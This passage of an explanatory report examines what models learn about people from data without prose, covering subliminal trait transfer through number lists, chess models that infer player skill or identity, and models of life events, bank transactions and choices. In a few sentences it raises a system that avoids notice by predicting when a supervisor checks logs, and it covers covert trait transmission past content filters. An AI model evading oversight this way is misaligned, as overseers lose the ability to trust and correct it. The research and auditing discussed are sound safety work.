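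In the second, more convincing test, the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged (14.7% of the collection) and trained a new model. Its rate of unsafe pictures was 13.6%, down from 16.6%. When both collections contained 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%. Missed images that at least one classifier could recognize therefore seem to explain between 1.5 and 3 points of the 16.6%.

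Images that all four classifiers missed would remain in both collections, so the test can't rule out a shared blind spot. However, it would have to be large to explain most of the unsafe pictures.

The training images were the output of other image generators, so the researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed. That model's rate was even higher, at 23.1%. They conclude that the generator can probably combine what it learns from individually safe images into an unsafe picture. For example, it might learn about knives from kitchen scenes and people from portraits, then draw someone holding a knife to another person's throat.

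Some of the ability may also have come from outside the filtered collection. The generator receives prompts through a text encoder, a separate model already trained on other data. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe content lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. The training method also used a pretrained image model, DINOv2, to guide the generator, and the researchers didn't test what it contributed. If developers of a restricted corpus use any pretrained component, they also have to consider the data it was trained on.

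### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the method.

1. The researchers tell one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
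3. The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

No detector for words, names or topics could find cats in these lists, because the signal lies in small differences between the numbers a cat-loving teacher picks and those the ordinary model would pick. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier researchers' finding that most of the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

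Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how the researchers fine-tune the student. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r)BA

W₀ is an original table of weights, B and A are two much thinner tables, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r determines how many independent changes the correction can make. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536.

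In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks, weak again at high ranks and absent with full fine-tuning. For example, the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

Subliminal learning also depended on the wording around the question. The researchers had trained the student in this example with Qwen's standard opening instruction. When they left it out in testing, the rank-32 figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

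Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how number lists can carry a preference. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activations in a fairly constant direction. That shift affects what it says about animals and, slightly, which numbers it picks. A student model that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, and its answers about animals change too. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference.

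This also explains why the teacher and the student normally have to be copies of the same model. Another model represents cats with a different direction, so the same numbers don't push it towards cats. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tested.

Other results suggest that LoRA isn't the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues can't explain these because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. The effect also occurs in much simpler neural networks, where Blank and colleagues note that it doesn't depend on the training algorithm. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reports experiments from October 2026 that used AI agents as researchers. These confirmed that the effect rises and then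 falls as LoRA rank increases, but the agents restored the cat preference at a high rank by applying LoRA only to the model's early layers.

Amjith and colleagues trained each student on 100,000 number lists, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used, and found effects beyond text. When cat students were used as the text encoder of an image generator, the generator drew cats 5.7 to 8.9 percentage points more often on two prompts about a favourite animal or creature. These students were also trained with LoRA, so the result doesn't show whether the effect can occur without it.

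The student may pick up the teacher's subject more than its attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. But for the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

For a restricted corpus, the risk depends on how the data was produced and which model is trained on it. No model generates sensor readings, and a new model trained from scratch isn't a copy of an existing one. The risk is greater if a developer uses an ordinary model to generate number lists, code or worked problems, then fine-tunes another copy of the same model on them. None of these experiments tested whether number lists can transmit a detailed model of humans, rather than a liking for an animal or a colour. Until someone tests this, a cautious developer would record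 which model generated each synthetic file and exclude files from models closely related to the one being trained.

Auditors can also examine the trained model. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in each student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words. Without using the training data, the method ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. It ranks some word first even for a student with no hidden trait, so the researchers needed such students for comparison. Because the method measures changes from a known starting model, it is better suited to checking fine-tuning than a model trained from scratch.

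## Models trained only on records of human choices

A language model wrote the number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments, but chess games, purchase histories and auction bids come from people. The example of Meera's click log left open whether a model trained on such records would form estimates of the people who made them. This is easiest to test with chess, because each game is a list of choices, billions of games are public, and every player has a rating that researchers can withhold from the model and then use to check what it has learned.

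### Sixteen million games and no prose

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, from scratch on 16 million games that people had played on the chess website Lichess. Their only input was the moves in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and their only task was to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules or the positions of the pieces.

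No word filter could flag this corpus. The models' vocabulary had 32 characters: the ten digits, the letters a to h and x, six capitals, and a few symbols. Those letters could spell "dad", but chess notation never puts them in that order. Translating the moves into English wouldn't help, because it would produce phrases such as "knight to f3". The public table of Lichess' *standard chess games* also has separate columns for usernames and ratings, which a detector could find. A developer who keeps only the column of moves removes every such sign that people played the games.

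Such data is plentiful. By October 2025, Lichess had published 7.14 billion rated games of standard chess. Developers of general models also use chess records. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen mentions that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800.

Both of Karvonen's models learned to play chess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, counting draws as half a win. Each of 100 sampled games had departed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't copying games from its training data.

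### Reading a player's skill from the network

The ratings in these experiments are Elo ratings, which summarize a player's results in one number. A player gains points by winning and loses them by losing, and an unexpected result moves more points. For a player rated d points above an opponent:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 500 points therefore corresponds to an expected score of about 95%.

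Karvonen ran the trained models on new games and recorded their internal activations between turns 25 and 35. He then trained a linear probe on these activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. He trained other probes to identify what was on each square of the board.

| Network | Players classified correctly | Squares identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, trained | 90.5% | 99.6% |
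| Smaller, trained | 88.6% | 99.1% |
| Larger, random weights | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Smaller, random weights | 70.2% | 75.0% |

The networks with random weights are the control. They have learned nothing, but their activations still depend on the moves they receive, so a probe can find some clues to the players' skill in them. Training added about 21 percentage points to the larger network's figure. Weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates how good the players are.

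The estimate is coarse. The test excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050, although most of the games fell between 1550 and 1900. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random weights.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. The difference is a direction in the activations that corresponds to higher skill. He added this direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the models played Stockfish. In half of the tests, each game began with 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores, again with draws counted as half a win.

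| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that began with random moves, adding skill multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that the random moves made the players look weak, so the model predicted weak moves for the rest of the game. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of games that began this way as low-skill. There was less to gain from the normal starting position, possibly because the average rating in the training games, 1,690, was already higher than the model's playing strength.

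These results are good evidence that the model uses something close to skill, though Karvonen concedes in the blog post that the probe could be detecting a feature that merely correlates with skill. Twenty random moves aren't much like a weak human's play, so the direction may partly represent how orderly a position looks.

### Predicting what a weak player will overlook

Karvonen's models had to infer the players' strength, but Maia-2, another chess model, receives the players' ratings as an input. It learns to predict the move that a person at that level would make, including mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies how it produces those mistakes. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses the best move at high rating settings but blunders at the lowest. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the chance of winning by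 more than 10 percentage points.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't detect a threat when it imitates a weak player, and another is that it detects the threat but predicts that the player won't respond. Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, at each of 11 rating settings. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. The model therefore contained information about the threat even when its predicted move didn't address it.

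The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of move. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest. Since the rest of the network hadn't changed, its states at low settings must already have contained most of the information needed to choose the better moves.

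Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. These layers generally did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so the retrained model isn't a stronger player overall. They also chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at high rating settings, and they don't claim to have found the only way the rating affects its play.

Maia-2 is nevertheless a small, concrete example of what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, a system that can predict what people will overlook. It represents a threat on the board and can also predict whether a player of a given strength will miss it. The study also suggests that asking a restricted model questions isn't enough to test it, because a model that gives poor answers about people may lack the information or may be imitating somebody who lacks it. Probes and retraining can help distinguish these cases.

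### One player among thousands

Many players share a rating, but their moves also contain information about them as individuals. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 63.7 million Lichess games by 16,181 players. The model turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. Training brings the lists for one player's games closer together and pushes different players' lists apart. To identify an unknown player, the researchers averaged the lists for 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among the candidates, each represented by another 100 games.

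| Candidates | Moves used | Players identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 active Lichess players | From move 15 | 86% |
| 2,844 active Lichess players | Whole games | 98% |
| 41,184 Lichess players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 high-ranking players | From move 15 | 31% |

A random guess among 2,844 candidates would be right 0.04% of the time. The training data did not include the players to be identified in the first two rows and the last row.

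Players are easier to identify from whole games because they repeat their favourite openings. A simple comparison of players' first five moves identified about 93% of them, so the 98% figure depends heavily on memorized openings. The 86% figure is more informative because by move 15 players usually face positions they haven't studied. Differences in skill don't explain the model's accuracy either. When the researchers considered only players rated close to 1900, the model identified 92.6% of them, though presumably from a smaller pool.

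The training method affects how far this result extends to other records. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave their model information about which games belonged to the same player, while Karvonen's models were trained on anonymous games. Many behavioural records identify each user by a recurring number, so a model trained on them can connect a user's actions even when they are months apart.

An earlier study, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), used ordinary move prediction, with a separate model trained to predict the moves of each of 400 players. The researchers identified an unknown player by finding the model that best predicted the player's games. This worked for 98.3% of players with 100 full games, but for only 11% with ten games and no moves from the opening phase. The players' blunders were also distinctive, and each model tended to predict the sort its own player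 made. A long enough series of moves can single out one person, as film ratings and phone locations can.

### Lives written as codes

A model can learn from government records of jobs, illnesses and incomes in much the same way as it learns from chess moves. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a model called life2vec on Danish records from 2008 to 2015. Their dataset covered about 3.25 million residents aged 25 to 65. Each job or hospital visit became a short string of codes. "POS_9210", for example, stood for a job in archiving and copying.

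The model first learned to fill in hidden codes and to recognize whether a sequence was in the right order. Savcisens and colleagues had divided income into 100 levels and given each an arbitrary code that didn't indicate its rank. After this training alone, the model's internal representations placed all 100 levels in the correct order and put codes for related illnesses, and for related occupations, close together.

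The researchers then trained the model further on known outcomes. In one task, it had to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die within four years. Death is rare and hard to predict in this age group. The model scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the best alternative.

The other task was to predict people's answers to four questions about extraversion, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. The researchers had questionnaires from 9,794 people. The model did better than guessing, but it was significantly better than an older type of neural network on only two of the four questions. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that much of the model's versatility comes from the data. Of all these experiments, the personality task comes closest to a person's inner life, and it required thousands of questionnaires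 to connect the records to the answers.

These records are easier to audit than chess games because each code stands for a human event. "POS_9210" comes from an international classification of occupations, so an auditor can look it up, as with the Wikidata codes described earlier, and run an ordinary topic classifier on the description. But a developer might treat the file as meaningless numbers if nobody has attached the codebook.

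*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) wrote life events in words instead. The study fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on the histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. Given part of a person's history, the model had to predict the next event and the age at which it happened. The table compares this model with two of the other methods the study tested.

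| Method | Right event | Right event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| XGBoost, a standard statistical method | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% |

Most of LifeSentence's advantage is in predicting timing, since XGBoost was almost as good at predicting the next event. The last row is the most relevant to a restricted corpus, because it shows a transformer, the same general type of network as Mistral, that was never trained on prose. That transformer was the least accurate method at predicting the next event. Liu and colleagues attribute their model's success partly to what Mistral had already learned about schooling, work and illness. Mistral is also very large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to prose.

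The same problem affects another of their findings. LifeSentence's generated lives reproduced the gender wage gap and the fall in mothers' earnings after childbirth. Liu and colleagues say the model recovered these patterns from event sequences alone, but Mistral's earlier training text very probably discussed both. To show that the survey records are enough, the researchers would need to train a model only on those records.

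### Bank accounts

Several banks and payment companies now train models on their customers' transactions. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) lists systems from Nubank, Revolut and Visa, and one that Starling Bank has trained on 15 billion transactions and plans to deploy in 2027. These companies haven't released their models, so Burakov trained an open one from scratch on a public dataset of 38.8 million transactions and 66.3 million location records from 100,224 bank clients.

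The bank had replaced every field with anonymous integer codes and rescaled the amounts. An entry might show that a client made a transaction of type 48 and subtype 31, along with which of 21 size ranges it fell in and the time since the previous event. The bank's codes have no public codebook, unlike the Danish occupation codes. Burakov's model learned to predict the next event in about two hours of training on a single graphics chip.

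He then used the model's predictions to estimate which clients would make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the following month, without giving the model any examples labelled with the answers. He measured the results by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a client who did so above one who did not (0.5 is chance). The scores for five kinds of transaction ranged from 0.79 to 0.92.

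A simple method could do much of this without a detailed picture of the client. It counted which kinds of event tend to follow one another, adjusted for how active the client had been, and scored 0.79 to 0.88. EventGPT beat it on two of the five kinds of event. On a wider set of 74 kinds, EventGPT did better on 48 and worse on seven, so it had learned something beyond these counts. Burakov also used EventGPT's internal representation of each client to predict who would take up one of four bank products. This scored 0.787, compared with 0.808 for a table of 114 hand-designed statistics.

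Transactions also contain clues to personal characteristics that they don't record. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) describes one test set in which each client's history consists only of times, merchant categories and transaction types. *LLM4ES* (2025) reports that CoLES, a method that learns from sequences of transactions, scored 88.2% when predicting clients' gender from this data, compared with 87.5% for a method built on a language model. For both methods, researchers trained the final classifier using the gender of some clients, which came from outside the transaction data.

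### Choices in psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model of human behaviour, using the largest collection of experimental choices. They gathered 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in English and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the descriptions and choices, with loss masking so that the model was trained to predict only the participants' choices.

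Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Based on the reported averages, it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialized models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted behaviour in some kinds of experiment absent from its training data.

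Llama had already learned about people from a huge amount of prose, so Centaur's success doesn't show what a model can learn from choices alone. A later test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) is more relevant. It took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and removed the instructions and the descriptions of what happened in each round, leaving only the letters of the keys participants had pressed. Centaur became less accurate on all four tasks but still beat the specialized models on two of them.

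Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or switch to the other one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly attributes much of the model's advantage to the links between successive choices. Both papers present this as a weakness, because a theory of the mind should explain how people respond to a task. It matters to an auditor because a file of key presses with no explanation can still contain regularities in human behaviour that a model can exploit. However, Centaur learned to use these regularities from data that included the descriptions, so the test doesn't show that a model could learn them from key presses alone.

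### How far skill is from a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant define a human model broadly enough to include any representation that helps predict people's behaviour. By that definition, Karvonen's chess models contain one, but it covers a single quantity in a single game. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models represent what a player believes, wants or feels.

Such limits are likely because training a model to predict the next move rewards representing whatever affects that move. Skill affects nearly every move in a game, so an estimate of it almost always helps. A player's religion or affection for a sister would hardly ever help, so training would do little to make a small model represent either. Frustration after a blunder might affect the next few moves, so a chess model could in principle learn to detect it, but Karvonen didn't test for this.

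A model can infer more from records that cover more of a person's life. Bank transactions depend on income, family and health, and the Danish records contain some of these directly, but the researchers measured whether a model could predict events or questionnaire answers. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that predictive success shouldn't be mistaken for an account of thought, and describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". This distinction is only partly reassuring for safety, because a system that wanted to avoid notice could benefit from predicting when a supervisor checks the logs, whether or not it represented the supervisor's reasons.

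A model trained only on records of human choices would still need to apply what it learned to situations outside those records. A chess model that predicts missed threats has no evident way to predict that an engineer will miss a line in a report. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur could predict people's choices in new kinds of task, including logical reasoning, but Centaur was built on a model that had already learned from prose. The models trained only on chess games were tested only on chess. To test for wider transfer, researchers could train one model on human chess games and another on games between computer programs, then fine-tune both on a small set of human decisions from an unrelated task, such as bids in an auction. If the first model learned the new task faster, it would have learned something about people that isn't specific to chess.

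### Games that no person played

For some subjects, such as board games, a developer can avoid the problem by replacing human records with artificial ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go, learned through self-play, and became stronger than any human player.

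Language models can also learn from games played by a chess engine. In his blog post, Karvonen describes training a model on games that Stockfish played against weaker and equally strong versions of itself. The table compares this model with one of the same size trained on human games.

| Training games | Squares identified correctly | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games from Lichess | 98.6% | 99.8% |
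| Stockfish against Stockfish | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The model trained on Stockfish games followed the board at least as well, so human games weren't necessary for that ability. Karvonen doesn't report a skill probe for it. It may well have learned to estimate skill too, because one side played at full strength while the other's rating ranged from about 1300 to 3200. To remove skill as a latent variable, a developer would have to train on games between players of equal and constant strength, or on random legal moves. An earlier model trained on random legal games of Othello, a simpler board game, also learned to follow the board.

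An estimate of a program's strength would probably be much less useful for predicting people. Stockfish's weaker settings don't necessarily make the mistakes people make, and strong chess programs are poor at predicting human moves, which is why researchers built the Maia models. This failure to predict people is an advantage for a restricted corpus.

A probe that finds a familiar chess concept in a model doesn't show that human games leaked into its training data. Karvonen notes that other researchers found such concepts inside AlphaZero, although it had never received a human game. King safety, for example, matters to any good player, human or not. Better evidence would be a representation of errors that are common among people and rare among programs.

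Self-play requires rules that a program can apply and a result that it can score. Chess has both, and so do some problems in mathematics and programming, where software can check a proof or run a test. Karvonen points out that picking at random from all the possible continuations, as the Othello researchers did with moves, cannot produce useful computer code. Shopping, driving and medical treatment have no complete set of rules for a program to apply.

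For these subjects, a developer would need a simulator, which requires assumptions about what people do. If its builders fit it to real purchases, its artificial customers will repeat some of the real customers' habits. The output would contain no record of any actual person, and an auditor who checked only the file's origin might classify it as machine-generated and let it through. The auditor would also have to check the data used to fit the simulator.

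Sometimes a developer can instead remove the people from the task. A model of a power grid could learn from the physics of transformers and from invented patterns of demand rather than household meter readings. It would be worse at predicting the evening peak, which depends on when people come home and start cooking.

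## What recorded choices reveal in principle

The models trained on chess games, bank transactions and life records all learned by predicting one part of a record from the rest. For any type of network trained this way, a short calculation shows how much the model can improve its predictions by estimating a trait of the person who made the choices.

### What a predictor gains from knowing the player

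Training usually penalizes a prediction by its log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action that actually happened. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter costs 2. Suppose two predictors make the best possible use of their information, and one of them also knows a latent variable such as the player's skill. On average:

loss without S − loss with S = I(S; A | H)

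- A is the next action.
- H is the history, meaning everything in the record up to that point, including the current position.
- S is the latent variable.
- I(S; A | H) is the mutual information between S and A given H. It is the average amount, in bits, by which learning S reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows H.

On each move, the better-informed predictor saves log₂ of P(A | H, S) ÷ P(A | H), and this mutual information is defined as the average saving. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the simpler version without a history. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) justifies log loss by requiring that rewriting the outcome without losing relevant information never increase the benefit of knowing S. It proves that when the outcome has at least three possible values, mutual information is the only measure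 of benefit that meets this condition, apart from a constant factor.

A model normally doesn't receive S, so it has to estimate it from the history. The best forecast is an average over the possible values of S, weighted by how probable the history makes each one:

P(A | H) = sum over s of P(A | H, S = s) × P(S = s | H)

An ideal predictor therefore behaves as if it kept updating an estimate of the player's skill. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Such a summary needs to distinguish two players only if their next actions are likely to differ, and no part of it needs to correspond to the English word "skill".

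### Thirty moves without a blunder

Suppose half of all players are strong and blunder on 2% of their moves, while the other half are weak and blunder on 10%. A strong player is 0.98 ÷ 0.90 = 1.089 times as likely as a weak one to make a move without blundering, so each such move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by 1.089. After 30 such moves in a row, the odds rise from even to about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

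Before the first move, the forecast chance of a blunder is 6%, the average of the two groups' rates. After 30 clean moves, it falls to 2.6%. If the player then blunders, the odds that they belong to the group that blunders less fall to a fifth of what they were, or about 2.6 to 1.

The table compares skill with an invented trait that barely affects play. Each forecast gives the chance that the next move is a blunder, and the last two columns show the average improvement per forecast over always forecasting 6%.

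| Trait | Blunder rates of the two groups | Saving if told the group | Saving from inferring it from 30 earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2% and 10% | 0.022 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Weak trait | 5.9% and 6.1% | 0.000013 bits | 0.000000007 bits |

Inference recovers about half of the possible saving for skill and almost none for the weak trait. The weak trait hardly affects the moves, so knowing it would be of little use and the moves provide little evidence about it. Thirty clean moves would raise the probability of the better group only from 50% to 51.6%.

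A model is unlikely to learn anything from a saving of seven billionths of a bit. Training estimates the model's errors from random samples of the data, and the noise in those samples would hide such a small improvement. A model of limited size would also reduce its loss more by using its capacity for other patterns. The smallest saving a model can learn from varies, because more data reduces the noise and a larger model has capacity to spare.

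Real networks only approximate the ideal predictor. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. Transformers trained on these sequences encoded something close to the correct probabilities of the states, though less strongly at some points during training. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small models that received two clues to a hidden cause. Each clue contributed separately and almost equally to the model's internal state, much as each clean move contributes separately to the odds.

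*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic data. A model trained on text with eight hidden states developed a noisier version of the ideal observer's estimate. A control model had seen the same states but hadn't learned how each one limits what comes next. It scored only about 0.08 lower on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. Much of what the researchers could read from the main model therefore didn't depend on it having learned the whole process. In all three cases, the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the hidden variable into artificial data.

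### Puzzles and tidy rooms

The calculation treats a choice as evidence about the chooser, whether the choice is how to word a question or where to put a vase. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. A transit problem is directly about people, because people will ride the trains. They add that highly abstract puzzles still contain information about their designers, especially if someone has adapted them to represent human problems.

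Kumar and Garrabrant give no measurements, but multiple-choice arithmetic shows how information about people could get into training data. Suppose a question asks for 3 + 4 × 2 and offers 11, 14 and 24. The correct answer is 11, and the question setter included 14 because pupils mistakenly add first. A model that learns to predict the wrong options in thousands of such questions learns which mistakes people make, even though the file contains only sums. But a setter's preference for whole-number answers would reveal very little that could help a system mislead a supervisor. How much puzzles reveal therefore depends heavily on how people wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a program-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

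Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, went further and inferred preferences from a scene without any record of actions. In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot sees only the room as she left it, and their algorithm infers her preferences from it as follows.

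1. It considers many sets of preferences that Alice might have.
2. For each set, it calculates how likely she would be to leave the room in its present state, adding up all the routes she could have taken.
3. It favours the preferences that make the present state most likely.

If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one on her way across the room. The intact vase is evidence that she wanted to avoid breaking it, so the robot walks around it. The carpets provide little evidence because they would look the same whatever she thought of them.

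In another version, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. The algorithm can't infer anything about her preferences from the unbroken vase, and the robot breaks it. When the researchers didn't give the algorithm her starting point, it also included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

Shah and colleagues used small simulated rooms, gave the algorithm a model of how the rooms worked, chose its features by hand, and assumed that Alice usually picks good actions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed the need for hand-chosen features but concluded that information from the scene can't completely replace direct instruction about what people want.

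This suggests that a warehouse inventory or a photograph of an empty kitchen can contain evidence about people who appear nowhere in it. The result is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would produce, because Shah and colleagues designed their algorithm to search for preferences. A model trained to predict scenes might learn only that vases are usually intact.

Their algorithm also had trouble separating some preferences. In one room, a battery was missing from the supply and a toy train was still running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state.

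### Why behaviour doesn't settle what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Their argument has five steps.

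1. Assume that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. More observation can't add anything, because the observer can already predict every action.
2. Choose any reward function at all. Some planner combines with it to produce the observed behaviour, for example a planner that ignores the reward and always acts as this person acts. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
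3. Now prefer simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any correct explanation has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that program.
4. Take the correct explanation and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and the planner always aims for the worst result. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.
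5. An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong each one is.

Steps 2 to 4 are mathematical results that assume a computer language in which the basic operations are short. Step 5 is a conjecture. The next table applies the argument to Meera, who bought a ring and returned it.

| Planner | What Meera wants |
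|---|---|
| Ignores what she wants and follows a fixed script | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what she does |
| Buys on impulse, then reconsiders | To save money |

All four rows predict the same purchases and returns. A friend of hers would offer only the last explanation, which needs extra detail about when she acts on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

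They also give an example from poker. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat Alice's hand, but he is betting confidently. Alice stays in, and two exactly opposite motives could explain her choice. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

Kumar and Garrabrant give a reversed sign in a system's objective as an example of a harmful programming error. Step 4 implies that a system that infers preferences from behaviour alone couldn't detect such a reversal, however much data it had.

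Economists have reached related results without assuming such strange planners. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews models in which people usually, but not always, choose the option they value most. In these models, choices reveal only differences in value:

log of (probability of a ÷ probability of b) = value of a − value of b

If someone picks coffee three times as often as tea, coffee is worth about 1.1 units more to them (the natural logarithm of 3). The choices don't show whether the values are 5 and 3.9 or 1.1 and 0, but this matters little for predicting what the person will drink. A more serious problem is that the value of an action can combine present enjoyment, expectations about the future and patience. For example, a person who never saves may be impatient or may expect to die young.

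More records of the same kind don't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce identical records but differ in which action a person prefers. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, even with unlimited records.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

One objection is that the same argument would rule out finding useful laws in physics. A law that just lists every observation would fit the data, yet physicists find useful laws by preferring simple ones. The reasonable explanation of a person might likewise be the shortest program for that person's behaviour. This is a fair criticism of step 5, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly by pointing to the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

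The objection doesn't refute step 4. Two physical theories that differ only by a pair of minus signs that cancel make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Two theories of Meera that differ in the same way also make the same predictions, but a machine built to give her what she wants would do opposite things depending on which theory it used.

The more constructive reply accepts the result and adds assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across many tasks, so that evidence about biases in one task helps with the others. That assumption alone isn't enough, because a person who consistently aims for the worst outcome would still fit the data. The paper therefore also assumes that people are fairly close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann had called for such assumptions. They point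 out that people must already share some, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

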